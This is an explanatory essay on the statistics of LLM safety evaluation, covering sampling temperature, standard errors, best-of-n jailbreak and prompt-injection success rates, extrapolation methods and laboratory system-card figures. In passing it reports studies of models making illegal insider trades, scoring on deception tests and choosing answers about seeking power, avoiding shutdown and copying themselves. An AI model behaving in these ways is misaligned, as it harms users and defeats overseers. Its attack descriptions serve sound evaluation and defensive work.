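The main reason to sample at the temperature users get is that changing the temperature changes the quantity being estimated. A rate measured at temperature 0.2 describes the model at 0.2, however narrow its error bars, and users who get temperature 1 may see a different rate. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chance of answering correctly varies across true-or-false questions, spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero.

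Lowering the temperature may not narrow the error bars either. When every verdict is a yes or a no, the two terms in the variance formula always add up to m(1 − m) at one trial per prompt, where m is the mean rate. The temperature can therefore change the standard error of a single run only by changing m. If m stays the same, lowering the temperature moves variance from the sampling term, which more trials can reduce, into the prompt term, which they can't. If the probabilities for Miller's questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the prompt term is 1/12 at temperature 1 and the sampling term is 1/6. At temperature zero each probability becomes 0 or 1, so the prompt term rises to 1/4 and the sampling term disappears. One trial per question is equally precise at both temperatures, but with many trials the variance is three times as large at temperature zero as at temperature 1.

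In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that comparisons between models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, had about the same total noise at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the noise came from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from the sampling of answers at 0.8. Wang tested only whether answers were correct, so the split may differ for refusals, but the arithmetic behind the total applies to any yes-or-no verdict.

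This is consistent with the earlier point that greedy decoding makes reruns agree, because a rerun uses the same prompts. The prompt term drops out of the formula if a team cares only about those prompts, but the team needs it to draw conclusions about harmful requests in general.

### Comparing models, and whether small tests are enough

When two models answer the same prompts, the better method is to subtract their shares prompt by prompt and calculate the standard error of the differences. Prompts that are hard for one model to refuse tend to be hard for the other, so much of the prompt-to-prompt variation cancels. Sampling noise then makes up more of the remaining variation, so repeated trials help more. In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, going from one trial per question to ten reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Detecting a difference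 of 3 points would take about 1,000 questions even with no sampling noise.

Commonly used safety sets have between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and papers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* illustrates the resulting uncertainty with a test of 150 prompts in which half the attacks succeed. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%.

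The paper also rechecks a prominent result. OpenAI researchers had reported that o1, an early reasoning model, was better than leading models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the public data support only half of this:

| | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | about 0.004 |
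| Harmless requests answered | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | about 0.12 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The overall finding still holds because OpenAI also ran larger private tests. The recheck has weaknesses too, since its counts came from measuring a published chart and its test did not pair the prompts. Pairing them might have revealed a real difference in the second row. When human judges replaced the automated one, the gap in the first row shrank to 92% against 90%, and standard errors don't account for a judge's mistakes.

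The paper gives a reasonable defense of small tests under "alternative views". They let university groups try ideas quickly, and large effects still show up. With 50 prompts and one trial each, a jump in attack success from 10% to 90% is an 80-point difference with a standard error of about 6 points. Researchers have also approximated scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with more than 15,000 questions, using 100 carefully chosen ones. Machine learning has also kept progressing in other areas despite noisy measurements.

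The argument about large effects is right, and nobody needs 1,000 prompts to show that an attack defeats a model. But most disputes are about smaller differences, such as whether one defence beats another by five points, and the argument doesn't help with those. The MMLU result is also less encouraging than it sounds, because the best 100 questions were chosen from 15,000 that had already been built, and safety researchers have no public set of that size in common use.

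The paper's own compromise is for each new benchmark to come with a small fixed subset for quick experiments, while headline claims use the full set. It also recommends that researchers:

- compare attacks at equal effort or equal success rates;
- report refusals of harmless requests alongside every defence;
- use several judges and check some verdicts by hand;
- document details such as number formats and prompt templates.

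It wants conference reviewers to enforce these rules, on the grounds that authors have had little incentive to follow them so far.

### Which deployment?

Sampling as users do is meant to measure a model as people use it, which is difficult because they use it in many forms. Default settings differ between programs, and companies that build products on a model often don't publish their settings. These companies also add their own instructions, tools and filters.

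A team can choose one documented configuration, such as the provider's default or the values in the model's configuration file, and report it with the result. The result then measures how often the model misbehaves under that configuration, which is narrower than how often the deployed model misbehaves. If the team suspects that the choice matters, it can repeat the test at a second setting.

The prompts are a bigger problem than the settings. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A mean rate over such prompts measures how a model responds to people who make harmful requests, which may be what a team wants to know, but not how it behaves in ordinary use.

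Broadwater projects the expected number of failures by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of queries. For Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, this gives about 5,400 harmful responses per 100,000 queries. The projection holds only if all 100,000 queries resemble the safety prompts in the test. The failure rate also comes from runs at temperature zero, not at typical user settings.

OpenAI has gone furthest in using realistic prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations with real users, has the new model write the next reply, and counts each kind of misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the company tested the method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For one of them, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their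 predictions before looking at any data from actual use.

The method worked well for large changes. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Its estimates were closer to the truth than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 such categories, and closer than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in all four categories that allowed the comparison. For smaller changes, its estimates were closer than the previous model's rate in only 3 of 9 categories, so assuming no change was usually more accurate.

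Part of the error comes from the earlier turns of each conversation, which an older model wrote. The method also needs a large store of user conversations, which outside researchers rarely have. Even so, its results are the best evidence that a mean rate can predict behaviour after release, because the researchers could check their forecasts against what happened.

### What the extra trials cost

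Generating and judging ten trials per prompt costs ten times as much as one. In Broadwater's experiments, one response and its verdict used about 1,800 tokens, so 100 prompts would take 180,000 tokens with one trial each and 1.8 million with ten. That is affordable for short answers but may not be for agents that work through hundreds of steps, where a team might manage only three or four runs per task.

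Generating responses often takes only a small share of the compute in an automated attack. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* reports that GCG, a common attack, takes 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt at its usual settings. A 500-token response takes about 500 passes, so generating ten responses to the finished prompt adds only about 2% more passes.

Survey statisticians have a formula for splitting a budget like this. If preparing a prompt costs c_p and each response costs c_r, the most precise result for the money comes from setting

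K = √[(c_p / c_r) × E(p_i(1 − p_i)) / Var(p_i)]

With the variances from the earlier example, and counting only these passes, the best number of trials per prompt is about 39 for GCG and about 19 for PAIR, an attack that needs about 60,000 passes. If prompts took no compute to produce, it would be best to run one trial each on as many prompts as possible. The objection that repeated trials use too much compute is therefore stronger for agent runs than for responses to an attack prompt that took a lot of compute to produce.

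### What an average hides

Two models can have the same mean compliance rate but very different risks. Suppose one complies with each harmful request 20% of the time, while another always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the rest. Both average 20%, and with one trial per prompt even their standard errors are the same. But the first model is unreliable on every request, while the second has 20 specific weaknesses that its maker could look for and fix.

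Repeated trials distinguish the two models, as long as the team publishes more than the average. After ten trials per prompt, the first model's shares would cluster around 20%, and the second's would all be 0% or 100%. The team can chart these shares, or tabulate them by type of harm, without running more trials.

Prompts that fail rarely are harder to find. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the term "hidden failure" for a prompt with no harmful response in its first five trials and at least one in the next twenty. A prompt with a 5% chance of failure per trial has about a 50% chance of meeting this definition. In a test of 100 prompts, it would add only 0.05 percentage points to the mean failure rate.

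## Reporting the worst of many attempts

A prompt that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time has little effect on an average, but someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Researchers who hold the third view think a safety test should report the chance of harm over repeated attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests with a single attempt per request underestimate the real risk, because attackers can automate their attempts and make thousands of them.

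Large numbers of attempts can also occur without a determined attacker. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions a day, so behaviour too rare to appear in a test can still appear after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives an example from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An attacker who sends one email containing hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes gets a thousand attempts, even if each agent reads it only once.

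The argument from scale is strongest for harms where a single failure is a disaster. For lesser harms, the number of failures is more useful than the chance of at least one, and it can be calculated from the mean rate and the number of requests. If one request in 10,000 goes wrong, a million requests a day produce about 100 failures. The chance of at least one failure that day is practically 100%, but it would also be practically 100% with 10,000 failures a day.

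### How small chances add up

Suppose each trial on a prompt has probability p of producing a harmful response. The chance of a safe response is then 1 − p, and the chance of n safe responses in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. In every other case there is at least one harmful response:

P(at least one harmful response in n trials) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each response has a probability p = 0.01 of being harmful, the chance that all n = 100 responses are safe is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. A hundred trials produce one harmful response on average, but the chance of seeing any is below 100% because some sets of 100 produce two or three and others produce none.

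| Chance per trial | 10 trials | 100 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The best-of-n rate for a whole test is the average of these chances over the prompts. A team has to apply the formula to each prompt and then average, because applying it to the mean rate gives a different answer. The two models at the end of the last section both have a mean rate of 20%, but the one that is unreliable on every request has a best-of-10 rate of 89%. The one with 20 specific weaknesses has a best-of-10 rate of 20%, and more attempts would not raise it.

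### Estimating the rate from stored trials

A team doesn't know p exactly and has to estimate it from stored trials. If k of the M trials on a prompt produced harmful responses, the obvious method is to substitute k/M for p in the formula. With 2 harmful responses in 100 trials, that gives a best-of-10 rate of 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%.

A better method is to ask how often a random selection of n stored trials would include at least one of the harmful ones, which is how *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains this estimator:

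1 − C(M − k, n) / C(M, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example, a selection of 10 misses both harmful trials only if both are among the 90 left out. The chance of being left out is 90/100 for the first and then 89/99 for the second, so the chance that both are left out is 80.9%. The estimate is therefore 19.1%.

Chen and colleagues introduced the estimator in 2021 to score programs written by language models. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) applies it to attack success and confirms by simulation that the plug-in method is biased. Its answer is too low on average because the formula's curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the answer by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

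In the example the difference is under one percentage point, but it can be huge when n is much larger than M. A prompt with a 0.5% chance of producing a harmful response has a 61% chance of producing none in 100 trials. In that case, the plug-in method would estimate the prompt's best-of-1,000 rate as zero, when the true rate is 99.3%.

The better estimator works only when n is no larger than M. At n = M it gives 100% if any stored trial was harmful and 0% otherwise, so a precise estimate for a single prompt requires many more than n trials. But one set of stored trials gives the rate for every n up to M. For the five prompts in the first section's table, with four trials each, the best-of-n rate is 45% for one attempt, 60% for two, 70% for three and 80% for four. A team that stops sampling a prompt at its first harmful response can't do this calculation.

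### What counts as another attempt

Both the formula and the estimator assume that attempts are independent and that each has the same probability p, whatever happened before. This is reasonable if a team sends the same prompt in a new conversation each time, with the same settings. It fails under greedy decoding, where a hundred attempts mostly repeat one response. It also fails within a single conversation, where an earlier refusal becomes part of the text the model is continuing.

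The formula also fails for attackers who adapt to earlier responses, so *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such attacks from its analysis. Someone who rewrites each request after reading the last refusal will probably succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

Kaur argues that an adaptive attack should count as one trial, however many messages it contains. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the previous reply, has made one attempt. A second attempt means starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. If an evaluator counted the hundred messages separately, one failed attack would look like a hundred pieces of evidence that the model is safe.

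In deployment, the n attempts are usually n different prompts from different people. If prompt i has probability p_i of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and found that it can be high even when no single prompt has a high chance of producing a harmful response.

### Predicting more attempts than anyone ran

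A company might want a best-of-1,000 rate but be able to run only 100 trials per prompt. It then has to extrapolate, which is difficult mainly because probabilities vary between prompts.

Figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how much variation between targets can matter. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection against the model succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when it operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. If every attempt on every target had that chance, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, as one would expect if attacks succeed quickly on some targets and almost never on others.

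The usual solution is to describe the variation with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. It can place most prompts near zero, most near one, or spread them evenly. The team chooses the α and β that make its counts of harmful responses most likely. Because the fit uses counts, it gives a prompt with no harmful responses in 100 trials a low probability, whereas the plug-in method would give it a probability of zero.

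For large n, Feng and colleagues show that the fitted distribution implies

best-of-n rate ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × n^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of prompts that have produced only safe responses therefore shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). A small α means that many prompts have probabilities very close to zero, so the share shrinks slowly. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave 40% of the previous share. If 40% of prompts were still safe after 100 attempts, about 16% would be safe after 1,000, for a best-of-1,000 rate of 84%.

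Feng and colleagues tested this method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They used 100 trials per request to predict the best-of-1,000 rate for all 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, then compared the predictions with the measured rates. The method's average error was 1.66 percentage points, and its largest error was a prediction of 82.5% where the measured rate was 88.6%. The plug-in method had an average error of 12.04 points and never overestimated the rate.

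This is good evidence that the method can extrapolate tenfold when attacks usually succeed eventually. However, the true rates were all between 72% and 100%, so the test shows little about a model that would reach only 2% after 1,000 attempts, the case a careful developer would most like to predict. The fit also applies only to one combination of prompts, attack, model and judge. For one attack on Llama, changing only the judge lowered the true rate from 97.6% to 88.0%.

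Kazdan and colleagues checked a similar method against 10,000 stored trials per problem, on AdvBench as well as mathematics and coding problems. It was more accurate than older methods, one of which fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales and sometimes predicted rates above 100%. They also saved trials by concentrating on the prompts that had succeeded least often. When n is large, it makes almost no difference whether a prompt has a 25% or a 75% chance of success per attempt, since either will almost certainly succeed within 20 attempts.

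A single Beta distribution may fit badly if the prompts fall into distinct groups. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses a weighted mixture of Beta distributions instead, and gives a formula, with a 95% interval, for the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a safe response counts as success, that chance is 1 minus the best-of-k rate.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict how risky the riskiest query in a large deployment would be. They generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances and measured how likely each query was to produce a particular harmful output. They then took 100 to 1,000 of these queries, kept the ten with the highest probabilities, and converted each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly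 as the score rises. They extended that line to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The probabilities were so small that even these errors amounted to less than 2 percentage points on average. In a smaller, more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions. Here the forecasts missed by 17 percentage points on average.

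The forecasts were more accurate for misaligned behaviour that didn't involve an attacker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under system prompts written for ordinary jobs such as sales or medicine. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing a misaligned answer were off by 5 points on average. Multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does when it can act freely.

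These forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear at scale, but too rough to publish as a failure rate. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contains, which will not hold for attackers who adapt.

### What a clean result shows

When all n trials are safe, p may still be above zero, but large values become implausible. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which n safe responses in a row would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The Wilson interval in the previous section reached 3.7% for 100 safe trials, rather than 3%, because it allows for error in both directions.)

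Kaur applies the rule to safety benchmarks. If a model gave no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the upper bound on its rate of harmful responses would be 0.57%, or about one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful responses.

Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass. A model with a true harmful-response rate of one in 1,000 would get through 520 prompts without a harmful response 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, or about 300,000 if the true rate is one in 100,000. Existing benchmarks are therefore large enough to support claims about common harms, but far too small to support claims about the rarest and most serious ones.

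A test that finds no harmful responses leaves the best-of-n rate even more uncertain. If AdvBench results put an upper bound of 0.57% on the mean rate, the formula allows a best-of-100 rate of up to 44% on the same kinds of prompts. One safe response per prompt is therefore weak evidence that a hundred attempts would all be safe.

### What laboratories report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards, which describe how a new model was tested, and each company counts attempts in several ways. The examples below come from their September 2026 cards and from Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6.

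| Model and test | Attempts | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, malicious coding requests | 10 per prompt | average refusal rate: 90.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, online influence campaigns | 8 per scenario at each difficulty level | median score at the hardest level |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection through a graphical interface | 1 and 200 | success rate at each: 17.8% and 78.6% |
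| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreaks over several turns | a range of n | curve of worst-case results over n |
| GPT-6 Astra, internal prompt injection test | not stated | average success in resisting each query: 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra, outside prompt injection test | 1, 10 and 15 | success rate within each number, 8.5% at 15 |

Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, so a refusal rate of 90.3% means that about 59 of the 610 runs complied. If those 59 were concentrated in as few requests as possible, the best-of-10 rate would be 10%. If they were spread as widely as possible, it would be 97%. Anthropic could show which figure is closer by publishing the actual rate, which it already has the data to calculate.

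The influence campaigns test what a version of the model with reduced safety training could do for a malicious user. Such a user could run the campaign eight times and keep the best result, so the median understates what they would get.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closest to following the third view. In its multi-turn jailbreak test, the model passes at a given n only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attacks, and OpenAI plots the result as n increases. An outside test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, used 1,810 curated prompt injections. These succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

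The same card gives the 99.79% average, which looks much safer. Under the formula, at least one of 15 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at most 3.1% of the time, so the number of attempts can't fully explain the gap between the two results. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist.

### Choosing n

The obvious objection to best-of-n rates is that n is arbitrary. OpenAI's outside test used up to 15 attempts, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 reports results for up to 200, and Feng and colleagues used up to 1,000. A developer can choose a small n to report a low rate, and the inventor of an attack can choose a large n to report a high one.

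Large values of n also make models hard to tell apart. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, ten of the 12 combinations ended above 87%. When software samples from the full distribution, every possible text has some chance of appearing, so every model would reach 100% with unlimited attempts. Only a cutoff such as top-p can reduce the chance of a particular text to zero.

Kaur's analysis shows why that is a problem for safety testing. In one illustrative example, an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against an acceptable one. One failure of that attack is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts on a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials. If the attack has an 85% chance against the acceptable model, even five failures are less informative than that one. Raising n until almost every model fails makes the test less informative in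 the same way.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate across attempts. If a judge wrongly marks one refusal in 200 as harmful, a model that never complies would still have a best-of-100 rate of 39%.

Providers may also notice someone who sends the same dangerous request hundreds of times, and block them. This is a good reason to test with safeguards on. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. But blocking doesn't justify going back to n = 1, because attackers can spread their requests over many accounts, and nobody monitors an open model running on the attacker's own computer.

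An attacker also has to recognise success. It is easy to spot one answer among 99 refusals, but much harder for a novice to tell whether the instructions in that answer would work. If many of the answers are wrong, the best-of-n rate overstates how much the attacker gains, unless the judge checks the answers for correctness.

Supporters of the third view can answer much of this by reporting the whole curve over n. Readers can then choose the number of attempts that fits their situation, such as n = 5 for casual misuse or n = 1,000 for automated attacks. A curve up to n = 100 on 159 requests takes 15,900 responses, and a Beta distribution can extend the curve to larger n, with the uncertainty shown.

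The number of attempts can also change which attack works better. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called text augmentation did worse than one called ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, text augmentation had succeeded on 93% of requests and ADV-LLM on 75%. A paper that reported results only for the first attempt, or only for 1,000 attempts, would have misled readers about which attack to defend against in the other case.

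A team can also report how many attempts it takes to reach a fixed success rate. Text augmentation against Llama 3.1 8B took 484 attempts to reach 95%, and the researchers predicted 466 from 200 trials per request. A defence that raised that number to 50,000 would make an attack more expensive, even if the best-of-n rate still eventually reached 100%.

Each curve holds only for the decoding settings used to produce it, since temperature changes how per-prompt probabilities are spread. A company deciding whether to release a model still has to choose a point on the curve. For a hosted model, a sensible choice is the number of attempts an attacker could make before the provider stopped them, which the provider can estimate from its records of blocked accounts.

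## How much temperature changes measured safety

Experiments that measure safety at different temperatures have produced very different results. In one, a model's rate of insider trading rose tenfold. In another, deception scores hardly changed. In two more, the average changed little, but the verdicts on many individual prompts changed. Much of the disagreement comes from how many prompts each experiment used and how close the models were to being equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe response.

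### A tenfold rise on one scenario

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found the largest effect. They used a published scenario in which the model plays a stock trader with inside information. A script supplies everything up to a single decision, and a trial counts as a violation if the model then makes the illegal trade. They ran seven models at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-p switched off and 300 trials per model at each temperature. Six of the models followed one of three patterns:

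| Model | Violation rate at temperature 0 | What happened as temperature rose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% | rose to 53.3% at 0.6, then fell somewhat |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% | rose to about 30% from 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | high | fell slightly, staying between 59% and 76% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | about 0% | stayed at about 0% |

DeepSeek's rise of 48 points is far too large to be chance. When the researchers repeated the same 300 trials six times at one temperature, the rates varied by 3 to 10 points, and sampling alone would produce about that much. (If the true rate is 50%, the highest and lowest of six such batches typically lie about 7 points apart.)

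At temperature zero, a deterministic model would have scored either 0% or 100%, because all 300 trials used the same prompt. DeepSeek scored 5.3%, which means that about 16 trials ended in an illegal trade. The likely cause of this variation is the rounding described earlier, which can change the text only where two tokens are almost tied. DeepSeek and Qwen3 were therefore probably close to a tie somewhere in their responses even at temperature zero, and a little added randomness had a large effect. Qwen3's rate had made more than half of its total increase by temperature 0.3.

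The temperature curves come from one wording of one scenario, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. At temperature 0.7, rewording the scenario without changing the decision moved DeepSeek's violation rate by up to 71 percentage points and Qwen3's by up to 49, so another wording might also give a different temperature curve.

The three models that never made the trade also didn't make it in any of the 27,000 reworded trials. Libert and colleagues point out that these models may have learned to recognise the published scenario, so their unchanged results across temperatures don't show that temperature leaves their safety unaffected in other scenarios.

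### Tests in which the average barely moves

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, found almost no change with temperature in a very different test. Each question lists who can contact whom, sometimes with a link missing, and asks whether one person can reach another through the chain. The model answers "Yes" or "No". Wu and colleagues look for two signs of deception. One is a consistent bias towards treating chains as complete or as broken. The other is a wrong answer about a long broken chain followed by a right answer to an easier question about the same missing link.

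Both scores stayed largely the same from temperature 0 to 1, so the researchers ran all their main experiments at 1. The check covered only OpenAI models and only chains of ten people. It could not include the o-series reasoning models, which accept only a temperature of 1.

With 1,000 questions in each category, this is reasonable evidence that temperature doesn't matter much for short answers averaged over many questions. It is weaker evidence about deception, since a model might fail on long chains simply because they are hard, and Wu and colleagues accept that neither score proves deception on its own. The format also limits how much temperature can affect the results, because only one word of each response counts.

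*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) also reports almost no effect of temperature. The experiment measured how readily a model switches its opinion as more of the agents around it hold the opposite one. For Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, the curves at temperatures 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 were nearly identical. The highest of these is well below 1.0, the default for several providers, so the check supports little beyond the paper's own results at 0.2.

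Tests of harmful requests tend to show small increases in harmful responses as temperature rises. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares temperatures 0 and 0.7. Models based on Llama always had a higher average harmfulness score at 0.7, but temperature had no visible effect on models based on Mistral. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran 100 trials per prompt on Gemma 3N E4B and found failure rates of 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The increase from temperature 0 to 1.0 is about two percentage points, or 38% more failures.

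Comparisons within a study can hold despite such shifts. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) measures how often GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B write insecure code when the prompt is well or badly specified. Temperature changed the rates, but worse prompts were still associated with less secure code. This supports the earlier argument that a biased measurement can still rank conditions correctly, at least when the comparison is within the same model.

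### Verdicts that change while the average stays put

An average can hide large differences between a model's responses to the same prompt. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models at four temperatures, with five seeds at each temperature. This gave 20 trials per prompt for each model, or 70,080 responses in total. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 trials.

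Those figures mix changes of temperature with changes of seed. The flip rates over the five trials at a single temperature show the effect of temperature more cleanly:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

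Flip rates rose with temperature for every model, although Qwen3 8B levelled off early. Full compliance did not rise with temperature and was lowest at 1.0, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that the models may have written less coherent text at that setting and so given less usable help. The study did not measure coherence, so this is a guess.

Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical products because they make behaviour more consistent. That is a good reason if the product needs predictable behaviour, but consistent behaviour isn't necessarily safe, since a model that complies with a dangerous request under greedy decoding will usually comply every time.

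Flip rates depend on how partial compliance is labeled. When Larsen counted it as full compliance, the average flip rate over 20 trials fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Counting it as refusal instead lowered the rate to 11.4%. Many of the flips were therefore between refusal and partial compliance.

Consistency also varied with the type of request. For Llama, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of the 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The headline figure may therefore mislead readers about how consistently the model responds to requests such as those for bomb instructions.

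Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They tested nine models at three levels of numerical precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 161 configurations and about 322,000 responses. A panel of six models judged the responses. Flip rates for the more vulnerable models rose sharply with temperature and reached 53.0% at temperature 1.0, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

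The 53% is a maximum, not a typical value. It also can't be compared with Larsen's 28%, because the flip rate depends on how many trials each prompt gets. But two separate experiments found that temperature can change the verdicts on many prompts without changing the average much.

Prasad and Pal also tested whether temperature does more damage to quantized models, whose numbers are stored with fewer digits to save memory. The combined effect of temperature and quantization was usually no larger than the sum of their separate effects, and four-bit quantization left attack success unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models.

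### Why Larsen saw flips at temperature zero

Larsen's flip rates under greedy decoding ranged from 4.9% to 12.0%, when they should have been zero. This was partly because the software ran in its ordinary mode, not a deterministic one, so the responses differed between trials. Llama gave identical text in all five trials for 73.4% of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did for only 17.6%.

The judge caused some of the remaining variation in labels. Larsen looked at the prompts whose five responses were identical, so any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such prompts for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5.

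At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge, because the model's responses to those prompts were identical. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 51 of the 81 flips, which is most of the apparent instability. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of about 45. This extrapolation is rough, because prompts with identical responses may be easier or harder to judge than the others.

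Larsen had left the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its provider's default temperature of 1.0, the same oversight that Tamba found in the Japanese safety tests. An easy partial remedy is to judge each distinct response once and reuse the label. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this, so identical responses always get the same label. Reusing labels doesn't help when two refusals differ by a few words and the judge labels one as partial compliance. Kadadekar's manual check suggests that such cases are common.

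Even if every flip at temperature zero were an error, the flip rate would still increase with temperature. Llama's flip rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6% with the same judge, prompts and number of trials. Judge error could still explain some of the increase, since more varied responses include more borderline cases. When Larsen kept only responses on which two different judges agreed, the flip rate for two of the models over 20 trials fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

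### How the average can stay still

Suppose a test has ten prompts. At a low temperature, the model always fails on two of them and never fails on the other eight. At a higher temperature, it fails 80% of the time on the first two and 5% of the time on the rest.

| | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on each of two prompts | 100% | 80% |
| Chance of failure on each of the other eight | 0% | 5% |
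| Mean rate | 20% | 20% |
| Flip rate over 5 trials | 0% | 32% |
| Best-of-10 rate | 20% | 52% |
| Best-of-49 rate | 20% | 94% |

The first two prompts became safer by 20 points each and the other eight became less safe by 5 points each, so the changes cancel out in the average. The best-of-n rate still rises, because the two bad prompts fail at least once in almost any set of 49 attempts, as before, and each of the other eight now has a 92% chance of failing at least once.

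Temperature would appear to have no effect on this model if a researcher reported the mean rate, but a very large effect if they reported the best-of-49 rate. At the higher temperature, the flip rate rises from 14% with two trials per prompt to 32% with five and 71% with twenty.

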